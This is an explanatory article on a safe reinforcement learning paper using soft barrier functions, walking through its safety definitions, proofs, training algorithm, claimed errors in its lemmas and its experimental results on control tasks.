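# Chao Huang's work on safe reinforcement learning with soft barrier functions

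## The safety problem and the barrier function

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains controllers to pursue a goal while avoiding danger. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of a system at each step, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. The policy that collects the most reward could still fly a drone into a tree, so researchers add a safety requirement.

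In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023, Wang, Zhan and colleagues study safety in random environments whose dynamics are not known in advance. The designer does know the unsafe region, the set of states that the system must not enter. The method trains a neural-network policy together with a learned model of the environment and a "soft barrier function", a function of the state that puts an upper limit on the probability of ever entering the unsafe region.

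Chao Huang is the eighth of the paper's nine authors. According to his University of Southampton staff profile, *Dr Chao Huang*, he has been an Associate Professor in the School of Electronics and Computer Science since February 2024, and his interests are reinforcement learning, formal methods (the mathematical verification of systems) and design automation for cyber-physical systems. He was at Liverpool when the paper came out, and before that he was a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University with Qi Zhu, the paper's last author. He now leads a British-funded project on safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. The preprint, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), does not list individual contributions, so it is unclear which parts of the work were Huang's.

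### What "hard" means

Write s(0), s(1), …, s(T) for the states that the system passes through in one run, U for the unsafe region and S₀ for the set of possible starting states. The paper's hard safety chance constraint, in its Definition 3.2, is

P( s(t) is outside U for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − η,

for runs that start in S₀. The number η (eta) is the tolerated probability of failure.

A "hard" constraint here applies to the states the system actually visits at each moment, but it does not guarantee that every run is safe. With η at 0.05, one run in twenty may enter the unsafe region and the policy still complies. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that comply with a standard chance constraint but actively steer the permitted share of runs into failure, because failed runs have a lower control cost. In one of its test environments, such a controller's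 unsafe runs had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its safe runs.

The paper also gives a weaker form of the constraint in Equation 1, which requires the probability of being outside U to be at least 1 − η at each time step separately. For example, if a system has an independent 1% chance of being in the unsafe region at each of 100 steps, it meets this condition with η = 0.01, but only about 37% of its runs stay safe throughout. Anyone who applies the method to a vehicle will want the whole-trajectory form, since a car that leaves its lane once has failed. The barrier argument below establishes that form, although the paper states the resulting theorem for each step separately.

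### The comparison with expected cost

The usual framework for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The designer assigns a cost c to each state and action, and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit C:

E[ Σ γ^t c(s(t), a(t)) ] ≤ C,

where a(t) is the action at step t and γ, the discount factor, shrinks the weight of later steps when it is below 1. Wang and colleagues object that such a constraint controls only a total. A high cost for visiting the unsafe region at one moment may be offset by low costs at others.

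Whether safe steps can offset an unsafe one depends on the costs. If an unsafe step costs 5, a safe step costs −1, and the limit is 0, a run with one unsafe step and ten safe ones totals −5 and meets the limit. The objection is sound for costs like these, which the group gave to the two CMDP algorithms in its experiments, where a state counted as safe if its cost was below zero.

A limit on expected total cost can enforce safety over a whole trajectory if the cost is 1 in the unsafe region and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. Safe steps then cannot offset unsafe ones, and the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. Because a run that fails has at least one unsafe step, the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* using Boole's inequality,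 by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Setting the cost limit C equal to η, the allowed probability of failure, therefore enforces the whole-trajectory constraint. The idea is older than the soft-barrier paper. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) had already rewritten chance constraints as cumulative costs, with a margin to make up for the difference between being safe on average and being safe throughout.

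This encoding is cautious, sometimes excessively so. If 1% of runs enter the unsafe region and each stays there for 20 steps, the expected count is 0.2, and a limit of 0.05 rules out a policy that is 99% safe. Discounting makes the constraint less cautious because it gives late failures less weight. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assign a cost of almost 1 to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step, where δ is the tolerated failure probability. The negative costs do no harm because they never add up to more than δ in magnitude over a whole run. Without discounting, their constraint guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ. For T = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, discounting lowers the guarantee from 95% to about 91.4% according to their formula, and a tighter limit restores it. A policy can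 still satisfy the chance constraint while violating the cost constraint.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, remove the overcounting as well. They treat the unsafe region as absorbing, so a system that enters it never leaves, and assign a cost of 1 only on entry. The undiscounted expected cost up to any given time then equals the probability that the system has failed by that time. With discounting, the expected cost becomes a weighted average of the failure probabilities over different horizons.

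Wang and colleagues knew of this method but objected that it needs a safe backup policy to take over when the learner proposes something dangerous, and that such a policy is difficult to obtain in an unknown environment. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but the cost does not depend on the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues use the backup policy to keep the system safe during training, and they require only that it be safe from the initial state with high probability, not that it be safe everywhere or earn much reward. A designer who can tolerate failures during training, for instance in a simulator, could keep the cost and drop the backup. So the claim in the caption to the soft-barrier paper's first figure, that satisfying a CMDP provides no safety probability, is too strong.

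A CMDP still differs from Equation 1 because it usually averages over starting states as well as chance events. A policy that always fails from 1% of its starting states can satisfy an average limit of 0.01, but Equation 1 excludes it because the equation applies to every starting state in S₀. A barrier function gives this stricter kind of bound.

### Four conditions and a proof

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. Wang and colleagues impose four conditions on it:

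1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
2. B(s) ≥ 1 for every s in the unsafe region U.
3. B(s) ≤ η for every s in the starting set S₀.
4. E[ B(s(t+1)) | s(t) ] ≤ B(s(t)), so that from any state the expected value one step later is no higher than the present value.

The barrier function's value is low where the system starts, reaches 1 in unsafe states, and on average never rises as the system moves. Condition 4 refers to the next state, so checking it requires knowing the system's dynamics. Since the true dynamics are unknown, the group uses its learned model instead, and calls a barrier built on such a model "soft". The proofs in this section therefore apply to the model's runs.

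Theorem 3.7 of the paper gives the model a safety probability of at least 1 − η. The proof begins with condition 4. Applied repeatedly, it carries over from one step to any number of steps, so the expected value of B at any later time is at most its value now. A random quantity with this property is a supermartingale. For a supermartingale that is never negative, and any c > 0,

P( B reaches c or more at some time ) ≤ B(s(0)) / c.

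Wang and colleagues take this inequality from Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, who used it to verify random systems in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). Jean Ville had proved it in 1939. Gambling gives a simple example. Someone who enters a fair or unfavourable game with 5 pence, and cannot borrow, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding a pound, because a larger chance would make the expected holding exceed 5 pence. The general proof is the same. If the process is frozen when B first reaches c, the expected value of B still cannot exceed B(s(0)). The frozen value is at least c in the runs that reach c and, by condition 1, at least 0 in the rest, so its expectation is at least c times the probability of reaching c.

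With c = 1 the theorem follows in one line:

P( s(t) is in U for some t ) ≤ P( B(s(t)) ≥ 1 for some t ) ≤ B(s(0)) ≤ η.

The first step uses condition 2 and the last uses condition 3. The event on the left is that the system enters the unsafe region at any time during the run, so the argument proves the stronger constraint of Definition 3.2, which covers the whole trajectory.

Very little of this is new. Prajna's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, which builds on the 2004 paper, has a theorem with matching conditions and nearly the same proof for continuous-time systems with known dynamics. Prajna's barrier must be twice differentiable because, in continuous time, the counterpart of condition 4 contains second derivatives. Wang and colleagues keep that requirement, although their discrete-time proof never uses it. Their contribution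 is to try to find such a function when the dynamics have to be learned and the policy is still changing.

The conditions do not depend on the number of steps, so the same η applies to ten steps or a million, as long as condition 4 continues to hold. By contrast, a bound that adds up the risk of each step grows with the length of the run.

### A random walk

A toy example shows how much depends on the choice of B. A walker starts at the integer 3 and at each step moves up by one with probability 0.4 or down by one with probability 0.6. It stops permanently if it reaches 0 and fails if it reaches 10.

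A simple barrier is the straight line B(s) = s/10. It is never negative between 0 and 10, equals 1 at the unsafe point, and falls on average, with an expected change per step of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.02. All four conditions hold with η = B(3) = 0.3, so the walk stays safe with probability at least 70%.

Now take a curve that stays low for longer and rises steeply near the danger:

B(s) = (1.5^s − 1) / (1.5^10 − 1).

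The barrier is 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 10. For condition 4, the expected value of 1.5^s after one step equals its current value, because 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1. The barrier therefore stays constant on average. At the start it equals 2.375 / 56.665, or about 0.042, which certifies a safety probability of about 95.8%.

The walk is the same in both cases. The second figure is the exact safety probability, so no valid barrier can certify more. The straight line gives a looser bound because the inequality does not account for the expected drop of 0.02 in the line's value at each step. The walk lasts 12.9 steps on average, so these drops add up to 0.26, the difference between 0.3 and 0.042.

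As Prajna points out, a valid barrier always exists, because the constant function B = 1 meets every condition with η = 1, but it gives no safety guarantee. The method therefore minimises η instead of accepting the first valid barrier. A low certified safety probability may reflect a poor barrier rather than a dangerous policy.

Sometimes no better barrier exists. Suppose that the walker bounces off 0 back to 1 instead of stopping. Sooner or later a long enough run of upward steps will carry it to 10, so the probability of ever failing is 1. No barrier that satisfies condition 4 at every safe point can then do better than η = 1, even if failure within the first hundred steps is unlikely, because the barrier doesn't take time into account. Prajna's version partly avoids this problem by freezing the process when it leaves a bounded region, but its guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

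Minimising η can also produce a false safety figure. Replacing 1.5 with 2 in the curve lowers the starting value to 7/1023, which would put safety at 99.3%. But the expected value of 2^s after one step is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 / 2 = 1.1 times its present value, so condition 4 fails. The walk actually fails about six times as often as the 99.3% figure implies. A search that minimises η without strictly enforcing condition 4 will drift towards barriers of this kind.

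## How the policy, the model and the barrier are trained

Wang and colleagues train three neural networks: the policy, with weights θ, a model of the environment, with weights α, and the barrier function, with weights β. The user supplies a reward function, the state space, the set of starting states S₀, the unsafe region U, and an environment in which the policy can run and produce trajectories. In the paper's drone test, a state is a list of 13 numbers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation. The starting set is a ball of radius 0.1 around one point in the air, with the drone at rest, and the unsafe region is an upright cylinder of radius 1 around an obstacle.

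The reward function also has to be differentiable, because training propagates the gradient of the reward back to the policy. Failures in the environment have to be tolerable, because the trajectories come from the current policy and nothing in the algorithm stops an early policy from entering U.

### One round of training

Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats the following round:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and in the model, and record the trajectories.
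2. Adjust α so that the model gives the real trajectories a higher probability. Steps 1 and 2 repeat several times before the round goes on.
3. Simulate trajectories with the model, and compute from them a barrier loss L_B and the average discounted reward J.
4. Adjust the policy and the barrier together:

θ ← θ − ∂L_B/∂θ + ∂J/∂θ,  β ← β − ∂L_B/∂β.

Each adjustment is a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that improves the score fastest. Only step 1 uses the real environment.

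### The model of the environment

The generative model (Equation 3) predicts the next state from the present one:

ŝ(t+1) = G(ŝ(t), π(ŝ(t))) + D(ŝ(t)) W(t).

Here ŝ is a simulated state and π is the policy. The drift G gives the model's expected next state after the policy's action. The second term adds noise, where W(t) is a random vector and the matrix D (Σ̂ in the paper) sets the size of the noise in each direction. Both G and D are neural networks. The paper calls W(t) Brownian motion, but in a step-by-step equation it has to mean fresh, normally distributed noise at each step. D depends on the state but not on the action, so the gradient cannot move the policy toward gentler actions as a way to reduce noise.

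The likelihood loss (Equation 4) fits the model to the recorded trajectories:

L_g = −Σ log P( s(t) | normal distribution centred on ŝ(t) ),

where the sum runs over the time steps and D sets the spread of the distribution. The loss penalises a model for wrong predictions and also for misplaced confidence. Suppose that a one-dimensional prediction misses by 0.2. A model with a standard deviation of 0.2 incurs a loss of −0.19 at that step. A standard deviation of 0.05 raises the loss to 5.9, because the model had almost ruled out such a miss, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.94.

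An implementer has to decide where each prediction starts. The formula pairs state t of a real run with state t of a simulated one, but two runs of the same random system drift apart by chance. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and nothing corrects it, two runs typically differ by about 1.4 after 100 steps. Even a perfect model would then have a high loss, and training would inflate D to compensate. Predicting each state from the real state just before it keeps this drift from building up.

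The method needs a model for two reasons. The first is to compute the policy's gradient. Suppose the barrier's value rises by 0.2 for each metre the drone moves towards an obstacle, and the model predicts that one more unit of thrust moves it half a metre closer. By the chain rule, an extra unit of thrust raises the barrier's value by 0.1, so training adjusts θ so that the policy uses less thrust. This calculation requires the derivative of the next state with respect to the action. The real environment returns only states, so the derivative comes from the model, which is a network that standard software can differentiate.

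The other reason for using a model is to check the barrier's fourth condition, that its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. Checking this at a given state requires sampling many possible next states. The model can start from the same state each time, whereas a real drone cannot repeatedly return to exactly the same state in mid-flight. This reason matters less for a user who already has a simulator that can restart from any state.

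Wang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are continuous and smooth, because their networks can represent only continuous functions. This assumption rules out contact. When a foot strikes the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and a smooth model blurs the change into intermediate velocities that never occur. The paper therefore excludes the contact dynamics of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and of Safety Gym, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In a later paper from the same group, *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (2023), Zhan, Wang and colleagues, including Huang, did train on Safety Gym. Their model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change, but it has no formal guarantee.

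### The two-level problem

Definition 3.3 states what the training is meant to solve. The upper level chooses the policy and the model to maximise

J − λ η*² − L_g,

where λ is a weight that the user sets. The lower level supplies η*, the smallest η for which some barrier function meets all four conditions on the model's runs. The upper level thus trades reward against the model's failure bound and the model's error.

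In this form the safety requirement is a penalty, so a user who needs a failure probability below 5% cannot set that limit directly and has to raise λ and retrain until the resulting η is low enough. Squaring η* also makes the penalty for small risks very small. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is 250 at η* = 0.5 but only 2.5 at η* = 0.05, so training would favor a policy with a 5% bound over one with a bound of zero if it earned three more units of reward.

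Solving this problem as stated would mean finding the best barrier for the current policy and model in every round, then computing how η* changes with θ. The group's earlier paper, *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to this by solving the lower level as a linear or semidefinite program and differentiating its solution. Algorithm 1 instead takes one gradient step on the barrier and one on the policy, both on the same loss. This takes much less computation, but each policy step uses the current barrier, which early in training may have little to do with the danger. The barrier value at the start of a trajectory is then not a valid η, even for the model.

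The update in step 4 has no λ either, so the reward and the barrier loss have equal weight. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore make the reward's influence on the policy ten times as strong, even though the task is unchanged. The barrier loss always lies between −1 and 3, whereas total rewards in the paper's rocket and drone tests reach magnitudes in the hundreds. An implementation should restore the weight, which will probably need tuning.

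Algorithm 1 avoids a problem in the definition by adjusting α on L_g alone. The definition also lets the upper level choose α to reduce η*. This favors a model that wrongly predicts a drift away from the obstacle, because that error makes the policy look safer, and only the L_g term counteracts this effect.

### What the barrier loss leaves out

The barrier loss (Equation 5) is the sum of three averages:

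L_B = mean of B(s₀) + mean of [1 − B(s_u)] + mean of [ B̄(next) − B(s) ].

The first average runs over sampled starting states s₀ and pushes the barrier down there. The second runs over sampled unsafe states s_u and pushes the barrier up towards 1. The third runs over simulated states s outside the unsafe region and pushes the barrier to fall from one step to the next. In this term, B̄(next) is the mean barrier value over several next states drawn from s. The requirement that B never be negative needs no term, because the network ends in a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

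The safety theorem requires its conditions to hold for every state, but the loss averages over states. For example, a barrier of 0.01 on nine-tenths of the starting states and 0.41 on the rest averages 0.05, but the bound that covers every starting state is 0.41. The loss therefore averages over starting states as an ordinary CMDP does, while the paper's own constraint does not.

The third term loses more information because increases and decreases in the barrier value can cancel out. For example, a simulated run that passes close to an obstacle might have barrier values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.02. The four changes are +0.28, +0.60, −0.80 and −0.08. Their average is zero, so the term registers no violation even though the barrier value rose to 0.90. The changes along any run add up to the last value minus the first, and Algorithm 1 takes its states from simulated runs. As long as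 those runs stay out of the unsafe region, the third term depends, on average, only on where they begin and end. Wang and colleagues object to this kind of offsetting in cumulative costs, but their barrier loss allows it too.

The standard remedy is to count only violations. If each rise counts in full and each fall counts as zero, the loss for the same run is (0.28 + 0.60)/4 = 0.22. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) builds its loss this way, adding up how far the sampled points violate the conditions. Zhan and colleagues also count only violations, but they require the network to satisfy each condition by a small margin.

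This change makes it necessary to sample many next states for each state. With a plain average, one would be enough, because the randomness of individual steps cancels out across states. It doesn't cancel out when the loss counts rises but not falls. With one sample per state, the loss would penalise even a valid barrier for every step that happens to move towards danger, as 40% of steps do in the previous section's random walk.

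Counting violations still covers only the states sampled in training, and Algorithm 1 has no step that verifies the conditions beyond them. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) adds a verifier that checks the conditions over a grid. Where a check fails, the verifier either refines the grid or returns the failing point to the training as a counterexample. If the loop of training and checking ends, the certificate is proved.

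### A barrier that never reaches 1

A smaller problem is that the sigmoid's output approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the barrier cannot satisfy B ≥ 1 in the unsafe region. This also affects the paper's stopping rule, which allows barrier training to end once the second and third averages are zero or below. The second average, the mean of 1 − B(s_u), is always positive unless the computer rounds it to zero, so a user has to choose a tolerance instead.

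The bound itself is easy to repair. The supermartingale inequality limits the probability of reaching any level c to B(s(0))/c, and c need not be 1. If the barrier is at least 0.95 throughout the unsafe region and at most 0.05 throughout the starting set, and condition 4 holds, then

P( the run ever enters U ) ≤ 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%.

Dividing the barrier by 0.95 gives the same result, because the rescaled function meets all four conditions with η = 0.053. The bound must be calculated from the barrier's lowest value in the unsafe region and its highest value at the start, not from the averages in the loss. If the barrier averages 0.95 over the unsafe region but falls to 0.5 in one corner, the bound is 10%.

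### Signs of failure and training time

A barrier loss that settles near 1 suggests that the barrier has learned nothing, because any constant function has a loss of exactly 1. For a constant function, the first two terms add up to 1 and the third is zero.

Barrier values that rise along a trajectory are a more serious warning. Wang and colleagues report that their learned barriers usually fall or stay level but sometimes rise, which they attribute to model error and to training samples that cannot cover every case. They also report that the third average settles at zero, but this offers little reassurance because the run past the obstacle described above also has an average of zero.

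A single rise in the barrier value doesn't show that the barrier is invalid, because a valid barrier's value can also rise by chance. To check, a user can take the state where the rise began, draw many next states from the model and compare their mean barrier value with the value at that state. If the mean is higher, the barrier violates condition 4. If it isn't, but the value keeps rising along real trajectories from similar states, the error is more likely in the model. Comparing barrier values along real and simulated runs also helps to check the model; in the paper's tests, the values were similar.

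Small violations matter because they accumulate. If the expected value rises by at most ε per step from any state outside the unsafe region, the bound over T steps becomes

( highest starting value + Tε ) / ( lowest value in U ).

With the figures above, a rise of 0.001 per step over 100 steps increases the bound from 5.3% to 15.8%. Rises that small are hard to detect. If the barrier's value at the next state has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.005, which is five times the rise. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes 2,500 draws.

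Training is slow for systems of this size. Wang and colleagues report about 8 hours for the cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart and described by four state variables, and about a day each for the rocket and the drone. They attribute the time to the computation the generative model requires. Tuning the weight between reward and safety on the drone task by trying five settings with three random seeds each would take about 15 days if the runs were done one after another.

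## What the safety probability shows and how the method performed

Wang and colleagues bound the trained policy's safety probability in three ways. Theorem 3.7, proved above, gives an upper bound on the probability that a run of the learned model enters the unsafe region. Proposition 3.10 extends that bound to the real environment, but only with unlimited data. Remark 3.11 describes a "practical" lower bound on the safety probability, calculated from a finite number of runs, which is the figure they report in their results.

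All three concern the final policy. According to Remark 3.12, 1 − η may not be a valid safety probability during training, when the model may still differ from the environment. The paper does not report how often policies failed while they were learning.

### The asymptotic bound

Proposition 3.10 starts from n real trajectories of the final policy, a model fitted to them by maximum likelihood, and a barrier for that model with bound η. As n grows, the model approaches the true dynamics. The barrier is then supposed to become valid for the real environment, which makes the policy safe there with probability at least 1 − η. The argument needs four assumptions:

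- The model comes from a finite class of candidate dynamics, and the true dynamics are in that class.
- The barrier meets its four conditions exactly.
- The trajectories cover the state space uniformly.
- The number of trajectories goes to infinity.

Finiteness alone is harmless, since a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each is one of at most 2^320,000 possible networks. But the true dynamics of a drone in gusty air are very unlikely to match any of them exactly. The second assumption is also stronger than what training achieves, since the barrier loss only pushes averages in the right direction. Coverage conflicts with the purpose of the method, because a policy that keeps well away from an obstacle collects no data beside it.

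A separate problem with the proof is that Lemma 3.9 is false as stated. According to the lemma, if the expected value of a non-negative random quantity X_n tends to 0, then the probability that X_n equals 0 tends to 1. But if X_n always equals 1/n, its expected value tends to 0 and X_n is never 0. The lemma's published proof shows that P(X_n > 1/m) tends to 0 as n grows for each fixed m, then lets m grow as well, wrongly assuming that the order of the two limits doesn't matter.

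Only convergence in probability follows. For any fixed c > 0,

P( X_n > c ) ≤ E[X_n] / c,

and the right-hand side tends to 0. In the proposition, X_n measures the largest difference that the model's error can make to a barrier's expected next value. A small difference is still enough to break condition 4 if the barrier only just meets it on the model, so the proof does not establish that the barrier ever becomes exactly valid.

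Lemma 3.8 contains a smaller mistake. It comes from a theorem in *FLAMBE* (2020), by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, that bounds the square of the total variation distance between the true and learned next-state distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Lemma 3.8 treats the distance and its square as equal. The distance still approaches zero as the number of trajectories n grows, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many trajectories.

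### A bound for an imperfect model

A bound that allows for a small model error avoids the faulty lemma. The derivation below is not in the paper, but it uses standard techniques.

Suppose that, at every state outside the unsafe region, the real and learned next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation. Barrier values lie between 0 and 1 (a barrier that goes higher can be capped at 1 and stays valid), so the barrier's expected next value differs by at most ε between the two. In the real environment, the barrier can therefore rise by at most ε per step on average. By the previous section's formula for accumulated violations,

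P( a real run enters U within T steps ) ≤ η + Tε.

With η = 0.05, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.15.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, prove a bound of the same form for known dynamics and a barrier that may rise by a constant amount per step. They also prove that if the barrier's expected value on the model shrinks by a proportion of at least ε at every step, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − η)(1 − ε)^T. This tighter bound lowers the example's figure only from 15% to 14%, but over 1,000 steps it gives 65%, whereas η + Tε exceeds 1 and is useless.

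The same bound, η + Tε, can be derived without applying the barrier to the real environment. A lemma in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) implies that the total variation distance between real and simulated runs grows at each step by at most the average one-step error. Entering the unsafe region is an event, so its probability differs between real and simulated runs by at most the accumulated distance. The average is over states that real runs visit, so the model has to be accurate only where the policy goes.

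The random walk from the first section shows how much the averaging can help. Its best barrier certifies a failure probability of 4.2% when the chance of an upward step is 0.4. If the true chance is 0.401, then ε = 0.001, condition 4 no longer holds, and the walk fails with probability 4.3%. The worst-case formula gives a bound of 14.2% over 100 steps. The averaged version gives 5.5%, because the walk lasts only about 13 steps on average and the model makes no errors after the walk stops.

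An ε of 0.001 is very demanding. If both next-state distributions are normal with the same spread, the model's mean prediction can differ from the true mean by at most about 0.25% of the noise's standard deviation. If gusts displace a drone with a standard deviation of 10 cm per step, that limit is about a quarter of a millimetre.

In an environment without noise, a limit on the barrier's steepness works better than total variation, because the total variation distance is 1 for any prediction error, however small. If the barrier changes by at most L per unit of distance and each one-step prediction is within d of the real next state, the bound becomes η + TLd. With L = 0.2 and d = 0.001, the bound in the example above is 7%.

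The theorem in *FLAMBE* can also replace "unlimited data" with a number. Treat each complete run as one observation and let K be the number of candidate models. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the real failure probability, averaged over starting states, is at most

η + √( 2 log(K/δ) / n ).

For the network with 10,000 weights, reducing the added term to 0.05 takes about 180 million trajectories, and the true dynamics must still be among the candidates. Networks often learn well from far less data than worst-case formulas require, but this theorem could not certify networks trained on so little data.

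### The practical lower bound

Remark 3.11 replaces the limit with a procedure for the final policy:

1. Run the policy in both the real environment and the model, and record Δ, the largest distance between a real state and the simulated state paired with it.
2. Enlarge the unsafe region to include every point within Δ of it.
3. Train a new barrier against the enlarged region.
4. Find the highest barrier value on any simulated trajectory, and report 1 minus that value.

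Enlarging the region is a sensible way to allow for model error. If every real state stays within Δ of the corresponding simulated state, a real run can enter the original region only if the simulated run enters the enlarged one. Δ also includes some chance divergence, because real and simulated runs have different random noise, and this makes the enlargement more conservative.

But Δ is only the largest distance in a sample, so the next pair of runs may exceed it. Wang and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor a confidence level. A confidence level is easy to add when the policy and model are fixed and the pairs are independent. In that case, 299 pairs give 95% confidence that at most 1% of future pairs will exceed the largest recorded distance. That 1% must then be added to the failure probability.

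Step 4 takes a second maximum over samples, which makes the result more pessimistic as the number of simulated runs grows. For a valid barrier, the highest value over the starting set already bounds the failure probability, but this step takes the maximum along whole trajectories. In the random walk, 4.2% of runs reach the unsafe point, where the barrier equals 1. A batch of 100 runs has a 98.6% chance of containing at least one of them, and the procedure would then give a safety probability of zero, although the true probability is 95.8%.

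An invalid barrier can produce the opposite error. For example, a function could be 0 outside the enlarged region and 1 inside it. If no simulated run enters the region, the procedure reports 100% safety, however likely the next run is to enter it. This function violates condition 4 wherever the model can step into the region, but the procedure has no check that would detect this. The practical lower bound is therefore an estimate, and it becomes a guarantee only if someone verifies the barrier and accounts for both sampling errors.

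### Four tasks and two baselines

Wang and colleagues test the method in simulation on four tasks:

- **2D system.** The policy steers a point from near (−2, 0) towards the origin while avoiding a small rectangle.
- **Cartpole.** The policy balances the pole upright without letting the cart move beyond −0.75 on its track.
- **Rocket.** The policy lands a rocket near the origin while avoiding an upright cylinder. The state has 13 dimensions and the policy controls three thrust forces.
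- **UAV.** The policy flies the drone described in the previous section to a point near the origin, using four propellers.

Huang and co-authors note that comparable work on learning policies with certificates mostly deals with systems of fewer than nine dimensions, so the rocket and UAV are relatively large problems for this kind of method.

The paper states a noise term only for the 2D system, whose second variable receives random shocks of size 0.2 dW. It gives no equations for the cartpole. For the rocket and UAV, it cites *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021), which defines the next state as a fixed function of the current state and control, with no random term. The group may have added noise without mentioning it. If it did not, only the starting state is random in three of the four tests, and each starting state either always succeeds or always fails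 under a given policy. The evidence for safety in random environments would then come only from the 2D system, the smallest task.

Both baselines are CMDP methods that learn without a model of the environment. PPO-L, which the paper takes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds an adjustable cost penalty to a standard policy-learning algorithm. The group required PPO-L's expected cost per state to be at most zero. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced the other baseline, FOCOPS, which calculates the best policy update under a limit on expected total cost, then fits the policy network to that update.

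To make FOCOPS safer, the group set its cost limit at −60 for the 2D system and cartpole and −200 for the rocket and UAV, and called this version FOCOPS*. Neither baseline used the first section's 0-or-1 cost, which bounds the failure probability.

The group trained each method five times per task and measured the empirical safe rate over 500 simulations from random starting states. The table gives means, with standard deviations over the five training runs in brackets where the paper reports them. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

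| Task | Method | Empirical safe rate | Practical lower bound | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | Soft barrier | 99.9% (0.09) | 97.6% (1.3) | −67.3 (4.9) |
| | PPO-L | 98.9% (0.08) | none | −66.3 (5.3) |
| | FOCOPS* | 98.7% (0.18) | none | −69.8 (3.2) |
| Cartpole | Soft barrier | 100% | 86.6% (2.9) | −24.4 (4.7) |
| | PPO-L | 89.3% (5.5) | none | −34.1 (6.7) |
| | FOCOPS* | 84.2% (4) | none | −15.2 (2.3) |
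| Rocket | Soft barrier | 100% | 89.9% (1.6) | −143.2 (1.6) |
| | PPO-L | 96.4% (6.3) | none | −151.4 (3.6) |
| | FOCOPS* | 100% | none | −249.1 (1.4) |
| UAV | Soft barrier | 100% | 93.2% (2.2) | −847.1 (6.5) |
| | PPO-L | 100% | none | −895.5 (4.3) |
| | FOCOPS* | 91% (4.2) | none | −734.1 (3.3) |

### Safe rates and rewards

The soft-barrier policies showed the clearest gain on the cartpole, where they stayed safe in every test run, compared with 89.3% of runs for PPO-L and 84.2% for FOCOPS*. On the 2D system, the only task with stated noise, their failure rate was 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for PPO-L.

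On each of the other two tasks, one baseline matched the soft-barrier method's 100% safety probability but earned less reward. That baseline was FOCOPS* on the rocket and PPO-L on the UAV. PPO-L averaged 96.4% on the rocket, but its results varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation of 6.3 points implies that most of the failures came from one of the five policies, so anyone using such a method should test the particular policy they will deploy.

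Baselines earned more reward than the soft-barrier method on three tasks. PPO-L led by one point on the 2D system, well within the variation between training runs. FOCOPS* was clearly ahead on the cartpole and the UAV, but its policies failed in 15.8% of cartpole runs and 9% of UAV runs. No baseline matched the soft-barrier method's safe rate while earning more reward.

A policy with a safe rate of 100% can still fail. If 500 independent runs produce no failure, the policy's failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, because a policy that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 500. If each of the five policies had its own 500 runs, their average failure rate is below about 0.12% at the same confidence, but any one of them could fail more often than that.

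Even so, counting failures gives stronger evidence here than the practical lower bound does. For one cartpole policy, 500 runs without a failure support a safety probability of about 99.4% for starting states drawn at random as in the test. The practical bound averages only 86.6% and has no confidence level. A valid barrier, however, would cover every starting state, including rare ones that random tests miss.

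The practical bound is below the empirical safe rate on all four tasks, as the authors point out. This is a weak test because the policies almost never failed, so any low enough number would pass. A harder test would use policies that fail in, say, 10% of runs and check whether the bound stays below 90%.

### The missing model-based baselines

Wang and colleagues say they left out other model-based methods with hard safety constraints because these need known dynamics, a safe initial or backup policy, or human intervention. That reason doesn't apply to model-based methods for CMDPs, and the paper cites one that learns a model of the environment. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* describes another close alternative, which learns a barrier directly from the transitions the policy collects, without a model of the dynamics.

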